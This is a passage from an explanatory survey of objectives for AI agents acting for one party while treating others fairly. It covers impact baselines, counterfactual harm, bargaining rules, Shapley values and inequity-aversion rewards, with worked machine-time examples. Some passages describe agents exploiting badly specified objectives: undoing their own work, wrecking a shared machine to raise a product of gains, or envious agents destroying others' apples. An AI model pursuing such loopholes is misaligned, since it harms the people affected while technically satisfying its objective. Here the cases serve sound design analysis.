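Designers also have to decide whether the reference agent starts at the beginning of the task or afresh from the current state before each action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the second option, called the stepwise inaction baseline, and penalises only negative changes. One reason for using this baseline is that the agent isn't penalised repeatedly for a single action. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where it fails. An agent opens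 the front door to go to the shop, and unless it shuts the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to shut the door. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the task fixes this, but can lead the agent to undo its own work. If its job is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it may collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the task reward for every state in which the vase is safe.

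### Comparing a person with what would have happened to them

All these methods compare two states of the world, and averages can hide harm to individuals. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%, so they look equally good. But half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

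To capture this, the researchers define harm person by person:

*h* = expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

The expectation covers what would have happened to the same person under a default action, given what did happen to them. The agent maximises U − λ*h*, where λ is its aversion to causing harm. If survival is worth 1 point, the harmless treatment scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers the harmless treatment whenever λ is above zero.

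Richens and colleagues applied the formula to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when harm was ignored and 17.3 mg when λ = 100. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

To set this baseline, the agent needs a causal model, because survival rates alone can't show who would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains. Such a change might be rare in practice, and the proof doesn't show how likely it is.

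Choosing a default action means choosing a baseline again. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, the obvious default is that he gets none, so she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone has to specify separately what Bob is entitled to.

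Comparison with the agent's absence also fails when someone else would have caused the same harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the harm is zero under the basic formula. Richens and colleagues handle this by calculating the direct effect of the theft while holding fixed the fact that Eve did not steal. Fleets of agents could run into this problem often. If two agents are both about to take a family's last available clinic appointment, the family would lose it even if one of the agents were absent.

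*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues against defining harm as doing worse than the default action, because the default action could then never be harmful. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, though blamelessly. The paper instead uses a default level of utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another action would have led to a better one. The level can depend on what people may reasonably expect. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

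Richens and colleagues reply that in the allergy case we should compare the drug with no treatment, whatever the guidelines say. This gives the right answer, but only by choosing the default to suit the question. A court can do that after the event, but a designer has to write a default into the objective before anyone has had an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues also argue that the alternative definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A different sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. The alternative definition counts the officer's decision as harmful because it allows a comparison with a rescue in which neither sniper fires.

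Beckers and colleagues show that people can disagree about harm even when they agree on the default. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. The manufacturer programmed only these two options, and the fence was the better one. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the stationary car. If harm is judged only against the options the designers gave the car, a manufacturer could make its product look less harmful by giving it fewer options.

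### The floor in the machine-time example

In version two of the machine-time example, if there is no deal, A runs 40 hours, B runs 20 and 40 stand idle. If A's agent maximises A's utility but may not push B below a baseline of 20 hours, it gives B exactly 20 hours and A takes the whole surplus, at (80, 40).

Now suppose that 10 of the idle hours are idle only because A's agent has reserved them. Without the agent, B would have taken them, so B's floor is 30 hours and the result is (70, 60). A contract entitling B to 35 hours would raise the floor again.

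| What sets B's floor | B's floor | Utilities (A, B) | A's gain over its own 40 | B's gain over its floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What B runs if the agent does nothing | 20 hours | (80, 40) | 40 | 0 |
| What B would run if the agent did not exist | 30 hours | (70, 60) | 30 | 0 |
| What a contract promises B | 35 hours | (65, 70) | 25 | 0 |

Each hour added to the baseline takes 1 point from A and gives B 2, so both have reason to argue about where it is set, and A might try to lower it with threats. Entitlements can also conflict. If A has a contract for 50 hours and B has one for 60, no division of 100 hours satisfies both. Setting each baseline at what that party would get without a deal avoids this conflict, provided all the baselines describe the same no-deal situation, because that outcome is possible for everyone at once.

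Whichever baseline the designer chooses, A's agent gives B the minimum and keeps the rest for A. It harms nobody by that standard, but B gains nothing from the deal. To give B part of the gain, the objective needs a rule for dividing it.

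## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains

Four bargaining solutions cover most common ideas of a fair deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the formula and main properties of each. A party's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. The table applies the four solutions to version one of the machine-time example, where nothing runs without a deal. If B gets *b* hours, up to 70, A gains 100 − *b* points and B gains 2*b*.

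| Rule | What it requires | In version one | Hours to A / to B | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of gains | Maximise (100 − *b*) × 2*b* | 50 / 50 | (50, 100) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain | (100 − *b*)/100 = 2*b*/140 | 58.8 / 41.2 | (58.8, 82.4) |
| Egalitarian | The smaller gain is as large as possible | 100 − *b* = 2*b* | 66.7 / 33.3 | (66.7, 66.7) |
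| Utilitarian | The largest sum of utilities | Maximise 100 + *b* | 30 / 70 | (30, 140) |

The Nash rule favours balanced deals because the product of the two gains is small whenever either gain is small. At the deal it selects, a slight change raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. For example, moving an hour from A to B at the 50-50 split raises B's gain by 2% and lowers A's by 2%.

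Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived the same solution from axioms and from a model of how people negotiate. Later economists supported the negotiation approach with a game in which two people take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with each refusal. If a refusal halves the sum, the first proposer gets two thirds. If it shrinks the sum by only 1%, the proposer gets 50.25%, as Garrido-Merchán calculates, and as the loss from each refusal approaches zero, the split approaches Nash's. So Nash's rule is a reasonable guess at what two equally patient bargainers would agree to anyway, which makes the deal easier to keep, though not necessarily fair.

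A designer can also build in unequal bargaining power by giving each gain an exponent before multiplying. If A's exponent is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, B gets 30 hours instead of 50. This is one way for an agent to favor its principal without ignoring the counterpart.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed different axioms, which lead to a different rule. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The rule is appealing because both parties make the same proportional concession. In version one, the maximums are 100 points for A and 140 for B, and each party gets 58.8% of its own.

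The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same number of points. B gets fewer hours because each hour gives it more points. Someone might want this rule so that neither side gains more from cooperating than the other.

The utilitarian rule produces the largest total, 170 points, compared with 150 under Nash's rule and 133 under the egalitarian rule. But it leaves A with 30 of a possible 100 points. A might accept that if the two deal with each other often and A sometimes benefits more.

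### Changing the problem to test the rules

People usually defend a rule by showing that no other rule satisfies a certain list of axioms, which are properties that a rule should have in every problem. Two axioms cause little argument. Pareto optimality means that the rule wastes nothing, and symmetry means that parties in identical positions gain equally. The others concern what should happen to the answer when the problem changes. The table shows B's hours after three changes to version one.

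| Rule | Version one | B can use only 50 hours | B's points count double | Version two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 41.2 | 33.3 | 41.2 | 40 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Utilitarian | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Doubling B's points doesn't change what B would choose, so one can argue that it shouldn't change the deal either, a property called scale invariance. Nash's rule has this property because doubling B's gains doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has it because it compares fractions, which don't depend on units. The egalitarian rule lacks it and cuts B to 20 hours, which are now enough to give B 80 points. The utilitarian rule lacks it too. It still gives B 70 hours when B's points double, but if an hour were worth half a point to B instead of two, B would get nothing.

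Capping B's useful hours at 50 tests Nash's most disputed axiom, which Kıbrıs calls contraction independence. Under this axiom, removing options should not change the choice if the chosen option is still available. Nash's rule gives the same division after the cap, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule reduces B's share from 41.2 hours to 33.3 because the cap lowers B's best possible outcome from 140 points to 100. B could still use all 41.2 hours. Whether the reduction is reasonable depends on whether B's claim rests partly on what it gives up by not getting its best outcome.

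Nash proved that his rule is the only one with Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. The machine-time example follows the same steps as the proof. Scale invariance lets us count B's points in pairs, so that an hour is worth 1 to each party. If B could use all 100 hours, the two would then be in identical positions, and symmetry and Pareto optimality would give them 50 hours each. B can use only 70, but this limit rules out only the outcomes where B uses more than 70 hours. An even split is still possible, so by contraction independence the answer is still 50 each.

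Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with monotonicity, which requires that if the options expand in one party's favour and the other's best possible outcome stays the same, the first party doesn't end up worse off. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two scores, can badly violate this requirement. Suppose A and B divide 100 hours. A scores 1 point per hour, and B scores 2 points per hour for up to 50 hours. Nash's rule gives B all 50 hours it can use, so B scores 100. New software then raises the value of B's first 20 hours to 4 points each but lowers the next 30 to two thirds of a point each, so 50 hours still produce 100 points. Every division is at least as good for B as before, and many are better. But Nash's rule now gives A 80 hours and B 20, so each scores 80, and B has lost 20 points by improving its software. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both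 parties' scores rise from 66.7 to 80.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, one party can still lose when the other's prospects improve. If B's useful hours rise from 50 to 70, A falls from 66.7 points to 58.8, though every earlier division remains possible. Under the egalitarian rule, no one ever loses when options expand. But its result depends on the units used to measure gains, and applied strictly it can waste resources. If B could use only 15 hours, it could gain at most 30 points, so strictly equal gains would give A 30 hours and leave 55 idle. The usual fix, leximin, raises the worst-off party as far as possible and then does the same for the next worst-off, so A would get the other 85 hours.

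People whose returns diminish quickly, or who dislike risk, tend to do worse under both scale-invariant rules. In the earlier example where A's utility is the square root of its hours and each party could use all 100, A gets 33.3 hours under Nash's rule and 38.2 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if reporting is honest. Kıbrıs cites a general proof that under either rule, a party benefits when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This is a concern for a designer who expects frightened or desperate counterparts, because they will most want to avoid a breakdown.

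### What the disagreement point does

In version two, each party has 40 points without a deal. A can gain at most 40 more and B at most 80. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both give each party half of its maximum gain, which means 40 hours for B and utilities of 60 for A and 80 for B. The two rules agree because the frontier is a straight line wherever neither party does worse than it would without a deal. One variant of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also counts outcomes that leave the other party worse off than no deal when it sets each party's maximum, and it would give B 38.2 hours.

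The utilitarian formula doesn't contain the disagreement point, so it still gives B 70 hours and leaves A below its baseline. Adding the mutual-benefit constraint raises A to 40 hours and lowers B to 60, but B then gets the whole surplus.

Rules that divide gains preserve the parties' initial inequality. If A could run 60 hours without a deal and B none, equal gains would give B only 13.3 hours, and the final utilities would be (86.7, 26.7). The philosopher John Rawls is the best-known advocate of a maximin principle, which favours the arrangement whose worst-off member does best. Applied to final utilities instead of gains, maximin would give B 33.3 hours and both parties 66.7 points. The egalitarian bargaining rule is also a maximin rule, but it applies maximin only to gains, so despite its name it leaves the final utilities unequal here.

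Two other criteria, from the study of fair division, do not depend on the starting point. A division is proportional if each of the *n* parties values its share at no less than 1/*n* of the value it places on the whole. It is envy-free if no party prefers another's share to its own. Neither criterion requires comparing one party's utility with another's.

In version one, half of A's maximum is 50 points and half of B's is 70, so proportionality requires B to have between 35 and 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky division meets this requirement by giving B 41.2 hours, and the egalitarian division narrowly fails it by giving B 33.3. Only the 50-50 split is envy-free, because under any other split the party with fewer hours would prefer the other's share. Nash's rule gives this split in version one but not in the square-root example, where A gets 33.3 hours and would prefer B's 66.7. Envy-freeness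 can also violate the mutual-benefit constraint. If A could run 60 hours alone, a 50-50 split would make it worse off than no deal.

### When the only way to share is a coin toss

Some goods can't be divided. Suppose A and B each need the same slot on the machine, and half of it is useless to both. Bargaining theory usually assumes that parties can agree on a lottery, and both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then pick a fair coin toss. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that this makes both rules irrational under the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under these axioms, a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes. If an arbitrator puts a value of *x* on A getting the slot and *y* on B getting it, the toss is worth (*x* + *y*)/2. This can't be higher than both *x* and *y*, so a rational arbitrator would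 never strictly prefer to toss the coin.

Peitler's alternative, relative utilitarianism, scores each party's disagreement outcome as 0 and its best outcome as 1, then maximises the sum. Giving the slot to A, giving it to B and tossing a coin all produce a sum of 1, so the rule permits any of them.

Peitler answers the objection that a toss gives both parties a fair chance by arguing that if people value a public draw, their utilities should include that value. A draw can also settle a tie or stop a biased arbitrator, but neither reason requires valuing the randomness itself. To remove these reasons, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator, parties who care only about who gets the item, and a device that destroys it with some probability and otherwise awards it at random. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would both use the device even if it destroyed the item 99 times in 100, because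 they rank any chance for both parties above certainty for one. Either rule is therefore a serious problem for an agent that handles all-or-nothing prizes.

The argument is weaker for machine hours, which A and B can share without a lottery. Peitler's central axiom requires that allowing lotteries never rule out an option that was best without them, so it doesn't restrict problems like the machine-time example, where a lottery over divisions adds nothing new. Economists have also disputed since the 1960s whether a group should obey axioms written for one person. Someone who thinks each party is owed a chance will reject those axioms.

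Relative utilitarianism has its own problem with dividing the surplus. In version two, each extra hour given to B moves B towards its maximum exactly as much as it moves A away from A's maximum. Every division that gives B between 20 and 60 hours therefore gets the same score, and an agent could keep the whole surplus for its principal without breaking the rule. Peitler accepts such ties and would allow a secondary principle to break them. In most ordinary deals, that secondary principle would then have to make the division fair.

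Peitler also designed a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know the parties' utilities, although the parties must know one another's. Each party proposes an option and states, on a scale from 0 to 1, how good it is for every party. If all the proposals match, the arbitrator adopts that option. If there are exactly two different proposals and their stated numbers add up to different totals, the arbitrator tests the one with the higher total. Each party in turn can accept it or gamble. The gamble lets the party choose any outcome with a probability equal to the number the proposal stated for that party, and otherwise leads to disagreement. A party does better by gambling if the proposal overstated how good the option is for it, which discourages exaggeration. Peitler proves that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the relative utilitarian options that leave every party better off than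 disagreement, provided at least one exists.

### Three or more parties

With three parties, two might do better by leaving the third out. Suppose A owns a machine and B and C each have customers. A and either partner can earn £60 together, all three can earn £90, and every other group earns nothing. The parties can divide the money however they like.

The Shapley value gives each party its average contribution to the group's earnings. If the parties join one at a time, each party's contribution is the amount by which its arrival raises those earnings. That amount can depend on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival.

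| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **20** |

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms together: the payments add up to the total, parties who contribute equally get equal amounts, a party who never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two tasks combined is the sum of the credits for each. A simpler method would pay each party what the full group would lose without it. Here, A would get £90 and B and C would get £30 each, for a total of £150, but the group earned only £90. Garrido-Merchán notes that machine-learning engineers often use this shortcut because it needs only one comparison per party, while the number needed for the exact Shapley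 value doubles with each party added.

The core is the set of all ways to share the total in which no group could earn more by leaving. It includes the Shapley payments of (50, 20, 20), since A and B together get £70 and could make only £60 on their own. But it also includes (90, 0, 0), because B and C can earn nothing without A. A division in the core is therefore stable, but it may not be fair.

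Garrido-Merchán gives a harsher case. Two people each have a left glove, a third has a right glove, and a matched pair is worth 1. The only division in the core gives everything to the owner of the right glove, because the other two can always undercut each other. The Shapley value gives the right-glove owner two thirds and the others a sixth each. An agent built to respect others' contributions would prefer the Shapley value, but one that has to keep independent firms in a partnership also has to consider the core.

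Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose any two of A, B and C can earn £90, and all three together also earn £90. A stable division must give each pair at least £90. Adding up the three pairs counts everyone twice, so the total would have to be at least £135, but there is only £90, so the core is empty. If they share equally at £30 each, A and B can leave and take £45 each. C can then offer B £50 to switch sides, and the new deal can be undone in the same way. The Shapley value is still (30, 30, 30). So is the nucleolus, which minimises the largest gap between what any group could earn alone and what it gets, then the next largest. The parties can still renegotiate either division unless something binds them to it.

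### Sharing things that can be copied

A dataset or trained model, unlike a sum of money, can be given in full to more than one party. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) proposes a rule for dividing gains of this kind. In one of its examples, a group of libraries and archives pool manuscripts to train a model that reads handwriting. Each member could receive the full model or restricted access, which is worth less.

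Their Balanced Reciprocity Axiom requires that any two members gain equally from each other's participation. For members *i* and *j* of a group:

(*i*'s reward with *j* − *i*'s reward without *j*) = (*j*'s reward with *i* − *j*'s reward without *i*)

For money, the Shapley value has this property. In the example with the machine owner, A gets £30 when working with C alone and £50 once B joins. B gets nothing when working with C alone and £20 once A joins, so A and B each add £20 to the other's payment. Filter and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that can be copied and add two requirements: at least one member gets the full value, and anyone outside the group gets what they could achieve alone. They prove that exactly one set of rewards meets all three conditions if adding members never lowers a group's value.

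Suppose three archives could each build a model alone, worth 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Working in pairs, the first and second could build one worth 3, the first and third one worth 4, and the second and third one worth 5. All three together could build one worth 6. The rule starts with the smallest groups and moves up to the largest.

| Members | First archive | Second archive | Third archive |
|---|---|---|---|
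| First and second | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First and third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second and third | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 3 | 5 | 6 |

An archive outside a group gets the value of the model it can build alone, so the third archive has 3 in the first row.

When only the first two archives take part, the second gets the full model, worth 3, and so gains 1 over working alone. The first must also gain 1, so it gets 2. When all three take part, the second and third archives each add 2 to the other's reward, raising the second's from 3 to 5 and the third's from 4 to 6. The simplest form of an earlier method based on the Shapley value would give the three archives 2, 4 and 6. The second would then gain 1 from the third's presence, while the third would gain 2 from the second's.

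Balance lowers the archives' combined score. Copying the model is free, so all three could have the full version and score 18 points between them instead of 14. Filter and colleagues reject this because it would leave no way to reward larger contributions. Limiting access may be necessary if archives would otherwise hold back their data and wait to be given the model. If they would share anyway, the rule deprives the smallest archive of something useful and benefits no one.

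It can also make newcomers a threat to existing members' rewards. In a four-member example from the same paper, one member's reward falls from 7 to 5 when another joins, because the rest of the group no longer needs that member as much. The newcomer's reward is also 2 lower because of that member's presence, so the axiom holds. "Reciprocity" here means that members have equal effects on each other's rewards, regardless of whether anyone has behaved well.

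### What should guide the choice

Kıbrıs notes that an axiom can suit one negotiation and not another, so a designer has to start from the facts of the case. An important one is whether the parties' points share a unit. If they don't, the results of the egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on an arbitrary scale, and Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is safer. If an agent knows only how each party ranks the outcomes, it can't use those two rules either. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 proof by Shapley that, for two parties with a continuous range of options, the only rules that depend on rankings alone let one party dictate the outcome or always choose disagreement. Other rules exist when there is only a short list of options.

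An agent that manages a long relationship should also avoid rules that can leave a party worse off for improving. Under Nash's rule, B would have done better to refuse the new software. Monotonic rules remove the incentive to refuse improvements, though the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can still give A a reason to resent B's progress. The agent also has to choose whether to apply a rule to each deal or to the total gains over time.

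If parties can leave an agreement, a designer can first find the agreements that no party would leave, then choose among them. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) do this in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* for two agents that plan routes through a network and can save time by meeting. They find the plans that neither agent would abandon on its own and use bargaining rules to select one. If a party can make disagreement worse for the other, rules for dividing gains may reward threats. The CoCo and ROSE values handle this problem differently.

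All four bargaining rules use only utilities and the disagreement point. Two negotiations with the same numbers therefore get the same answer, even if B needs the hours to read hospital scans in one and to generate advertisements in the other. The same is true if A promised B the hours last week in only one of them. Critics of bargaining theory have long objected to this. A designer who thinks need or promises should matter has to include them in the baseline, the utilities or a separate constraint.

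Finally, each party will prefer the rule that gives it more. In version one, A does best under equal gains, with 66.7 hours, and B does best under the largest total, with 70. Each could defend its preference with respectable axioms. An agent that picks a rule for each deal can choose whichever suits its principal, so the developer should fix the rule before knowing which side the agent will be on.

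## Writing the rule into the objective

A rule for sharing gains affects an agent only once a developer turns it into something the agent maximises or obeys. The table applies five common ways of doing this to version one of the machine-time example, where the agent acts for A. If B gets *b* hours, up to 70, A has 100 − *b* points and B has 2*b*. The last two rows add a guarantee that B gets at least 20 hours, worth 40 points.

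| Encoding | What the agent does | Hours to B | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on B's points | Maximises A's points + *w* × B's points | 0 if *w* is below 0.5, 70 if above | A tiny change in *w* moves the result from one extreme to the other |
| Inequity penalty | Maximises A's points − β × A's lead over B | 0 if β is below 1/3, 33.3 if above | The agent may destroy value to narrow a gap |
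| Welfare function (here Nash's) | Maximises A's gain × B's gain | 50 | Two losses multiply to a positive number |
| Hard constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ | Maximises A's points + λ × (B's points − 40), while λ adjusts | 20 | B's hours may swing between 0 and 70 during learning |
| Filter | Maximises A's points among the actions that leave B 20 hours | 20 | Earlier steps can leave the agent with no good action that the filter allows |

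### A weight on the other party's points

The simplest encoding adds the other party's reward, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own. The caring coefficients in *Be Considerate* are weights of this kind. In the example the agent maximises

(100 − *b*) + *w* × 2*b* = 100 + (2*w* − 1)*b*

Each hour given to B lowers the score by 0.02 at *w* = 0.49, so B gets nothing, but raises it by 0.02 at *w* = 0.51, so B gets all 70 hours it can use. At exactly 0.5, every division scores 100. No weight makes an even split the only best choice, because the frontier is a straight line and a weighted sum is highest at one end. Weights work better when returns diminish. If A's points were ten times the square root of its hours, a weight of 0.3 would give B about 31 hours and a weight of 0.35 about 49.

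In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a large enough weight *w* on the other player's payoff removes the incentive to defect. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 + 3*w* and defecting scores 5, so cooperating is at least as good once *w* reaches 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating scores 5*w* and defecting scores 1 + *w*, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. From 2/3 upwards, cooperation is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player does best to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, so one player could end up consistently exploiting the other.

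In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2024) look for the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation remains dominant. The players transfer part of their rewards to each other instead of only valuing each other's rewards. If each player in the dilemma above keeps a share *s* and passes on the rest, mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, but exploiting a cooperator gives only 5*s*, so *s* can be at most 0.6. Each player therefore has to give away 40% of its reward, and the ratio of the share given away to the share kept is again 2/3. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, giving away 25% would be enough, so the share that players must give away also measures how severe a dilemma is.

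Like simple generosity, a fixed weight does not protect against a player who always defects. Protection requires rewards that depend on how the other player behaves.

### A penalty on inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known formula for disliking unequal outcomes in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two players it is

U = own reward − α × max(other's reward − own reward, 0) − β × max(own reward − other's reward, 0)

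The coefficient α sets how much a player dislikes being behind, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead. With more than two players, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the two terms as simple models of envy and guilt.

In the machine-time example, each hour that A gives up lowers its score by 1 point and its lead by 3, so A gives hours away if 3β is greater than 1. It stops after giving away 33.3 hours, when both parties have 66.7 points. This is the egalitarian division, so it depends on the units in the same way. A also switches abruptly from giving nothing to giving 33.3 hours when β passes 1/3. Human behavior is more gradual. Hughes and colleagues note that in experiments where one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, most people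 give between 10% and 50%. Under the formula, each person would give either nothing or exactly half, unless their β is exactly ½.

Like requiring strictly equal gains, this objective can leave hours idle. If β is above 1 and B can't use any more hours, A's agent will leave hours unused just to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values as implausible for people. The α term is a bigger problem because it rewards harming anyone who is ahead. Suppose an agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 can give up 1 point to deduct 50 from a player who is 10 points ahead. Doing so removes an envy penalty of 50 and leaves the agent 39 points ahead, which adds a guilt penalty of about 2. After subtracting the point it gave up, the agent's score rises by about 47, although the two players have lost 51 points between them.

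In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with β of at least 0.4 does best to cooperate with a cooperator, since defecting would score 5 − 5β, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Against a defector, the player still does best to defect. Two such players can sustain cooperation if each expects it from the other, but mutual defection is also stable.

The coefficients and the fine in that example come from Hughes and colleagues' experiments at DeepMind, which extended the formula from one-off choices to games lasting many steps. Groups of five agents learned to play two games on a grid. Each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, and an apple was worth 1 point in both games.

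- In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up there, and each episode starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples.
- In Harvest, the chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many others remain nearby. It is 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Agents that pick too fast strip the area for good.

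Since rewards arrive at different times, the researchers compared running scores instead of single rewards:

running score = *d* × previous running score + latest reward

Here *d* is a number below 1 that makes old rewards fade from an agent's running score, and every agent could see everyone's score. The fading score helps explain how a β as small as 0.05 could matter. If *d* is 0.97, an agent that gets one apple more than everybody else loses 0.05 points immediately and keeps losing smaller amounts as the apple fades from its score. These losses total about 1.7 points, more than the apple was worth.

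Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilt-prone agents consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help in that game. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five could keep the apples from running out by fining those who picked too many, although the group lost a huge amount to the fines.

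Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how an agent can narrow the gap between its rewards and others'. In Cleanup, cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead, because it produces apples for others. In Harvest, the inequity penalty comes just when an agent has picked too much, which makes the mistake easy to learn from. Their delay test supports this explanation, because the penalty stopped helping when it reached the agents late.

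The guilty agents were easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that removed the other player's uncollected apples, though they gained nothing. The agents also needed to see each other's rewards, which a real counterpart would rarely reveal. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims for cooperation without that information.

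### A welfare function

A designer can also replace the agent's own reward with a formula that treats the parties' points together from the start. One family of welfare functions includes three of the bargaining rules as special cases when both parties get nothing without a deal:

W = (½ × A's points^ρ + ½ × B's points^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ can be anything up to 1, and lower values favour equality more. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain average, so maximising it gives the utilitarian division. As ρ approaches 0 it gives Nash's division, and as ρ falls without limit it gives the egalitarian one. In version one:

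| ρ | 1 | 0.5 | Near 0 | −1 | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to B | 70 | 66.7 | 50 | 41.4 | 33.3 |

Changing ρ moves the result gradually, which changing a weight could not do here. But the formula can go wrong when someone loses. In version two, each party has 40 points without a deal, and Nash's division gives gains of 20 and 40, with a product of 800. If the agent wrecks the machine and both parties end up with nothing, their gains are −40 and −40, with a product of 1,600, so an agent that simply multiplies gains would wreck the machine. Developers often add the logarithms of the gains instead, which gives the same answer when both gains are positive and is undefined when either is negative. However, the logarithm becomes very steep near zero, which can make learning unstable.

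In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a version of this formula with unequal weights. They argue that altruism gets agents to contribute, while a preference for fairness gets them to share the work. They tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. After searching over settings, they gave each agent a weight of 0.3 on its own rewards and 0.7 on its partner's, with ρ = 0.2. Their version handles positive and negative totals separately to avoid the problem with losses.

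The table shows the results of ten training runs per method. An agent counts as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode.

| What each agent maximised | Runs in which both cleaned | Average reward per episode, both agents together |
|---|---|---|
| The combined formula | 9 | 310 |
| The average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 180 |
| Its own reward with inequity penalties | 2 | 140 |
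| Its own reward | 0 | 120 |

The agents in the second row were trained to maximise the group's reward, yet they collected much less of it than the agents with the combined formula. One of them did all the cleaning while the other picked the apples, and they never learned anything better, so the fault lay in the training rather than the objective. Hughes and colleagues had already warned that an agent rewarded for the group's results gets credit for things its partners did, which makes it hard to learn what its own actions achieve. A formula that slightly misstates the designer's goal can lead to better results if it is easier to learn from.

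Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings. More weight on the partner led to more cleaning, but with almost no weight on an agent's own rewards, both the cleaning and the apples were divided very unevenly. Lowering ρ left total cleaning about the same but spread it more evenly. In Harvest, where rewards were already fairly equal, the preference for fairness had little effect, and most of the effect came from the altruism. The Harvest comparison used only one random seed, so it is weaker evidence. The agents also rarely punished free riders. The paper came out in July 2026, but its header lists a 2022 conference, and it doesn't compare the formula with newer methods.

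With these Cleanup settings, an agent acting for A in the machine-time example would give B all 70 hours. The settings worked in Cleanup because both agents had them. If a firm gave them to its own negotiating agent and the other side's agent was selfish, the firm would probably get a poor deal.

### Floors: multipliers and filters

To enforce a floor of 40 points for B as a hard constraint, a learning algorithm can use a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that rises while B is below the floor and falls while B is above it:

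new λ = max(0, λ + η × (40 − B's points))

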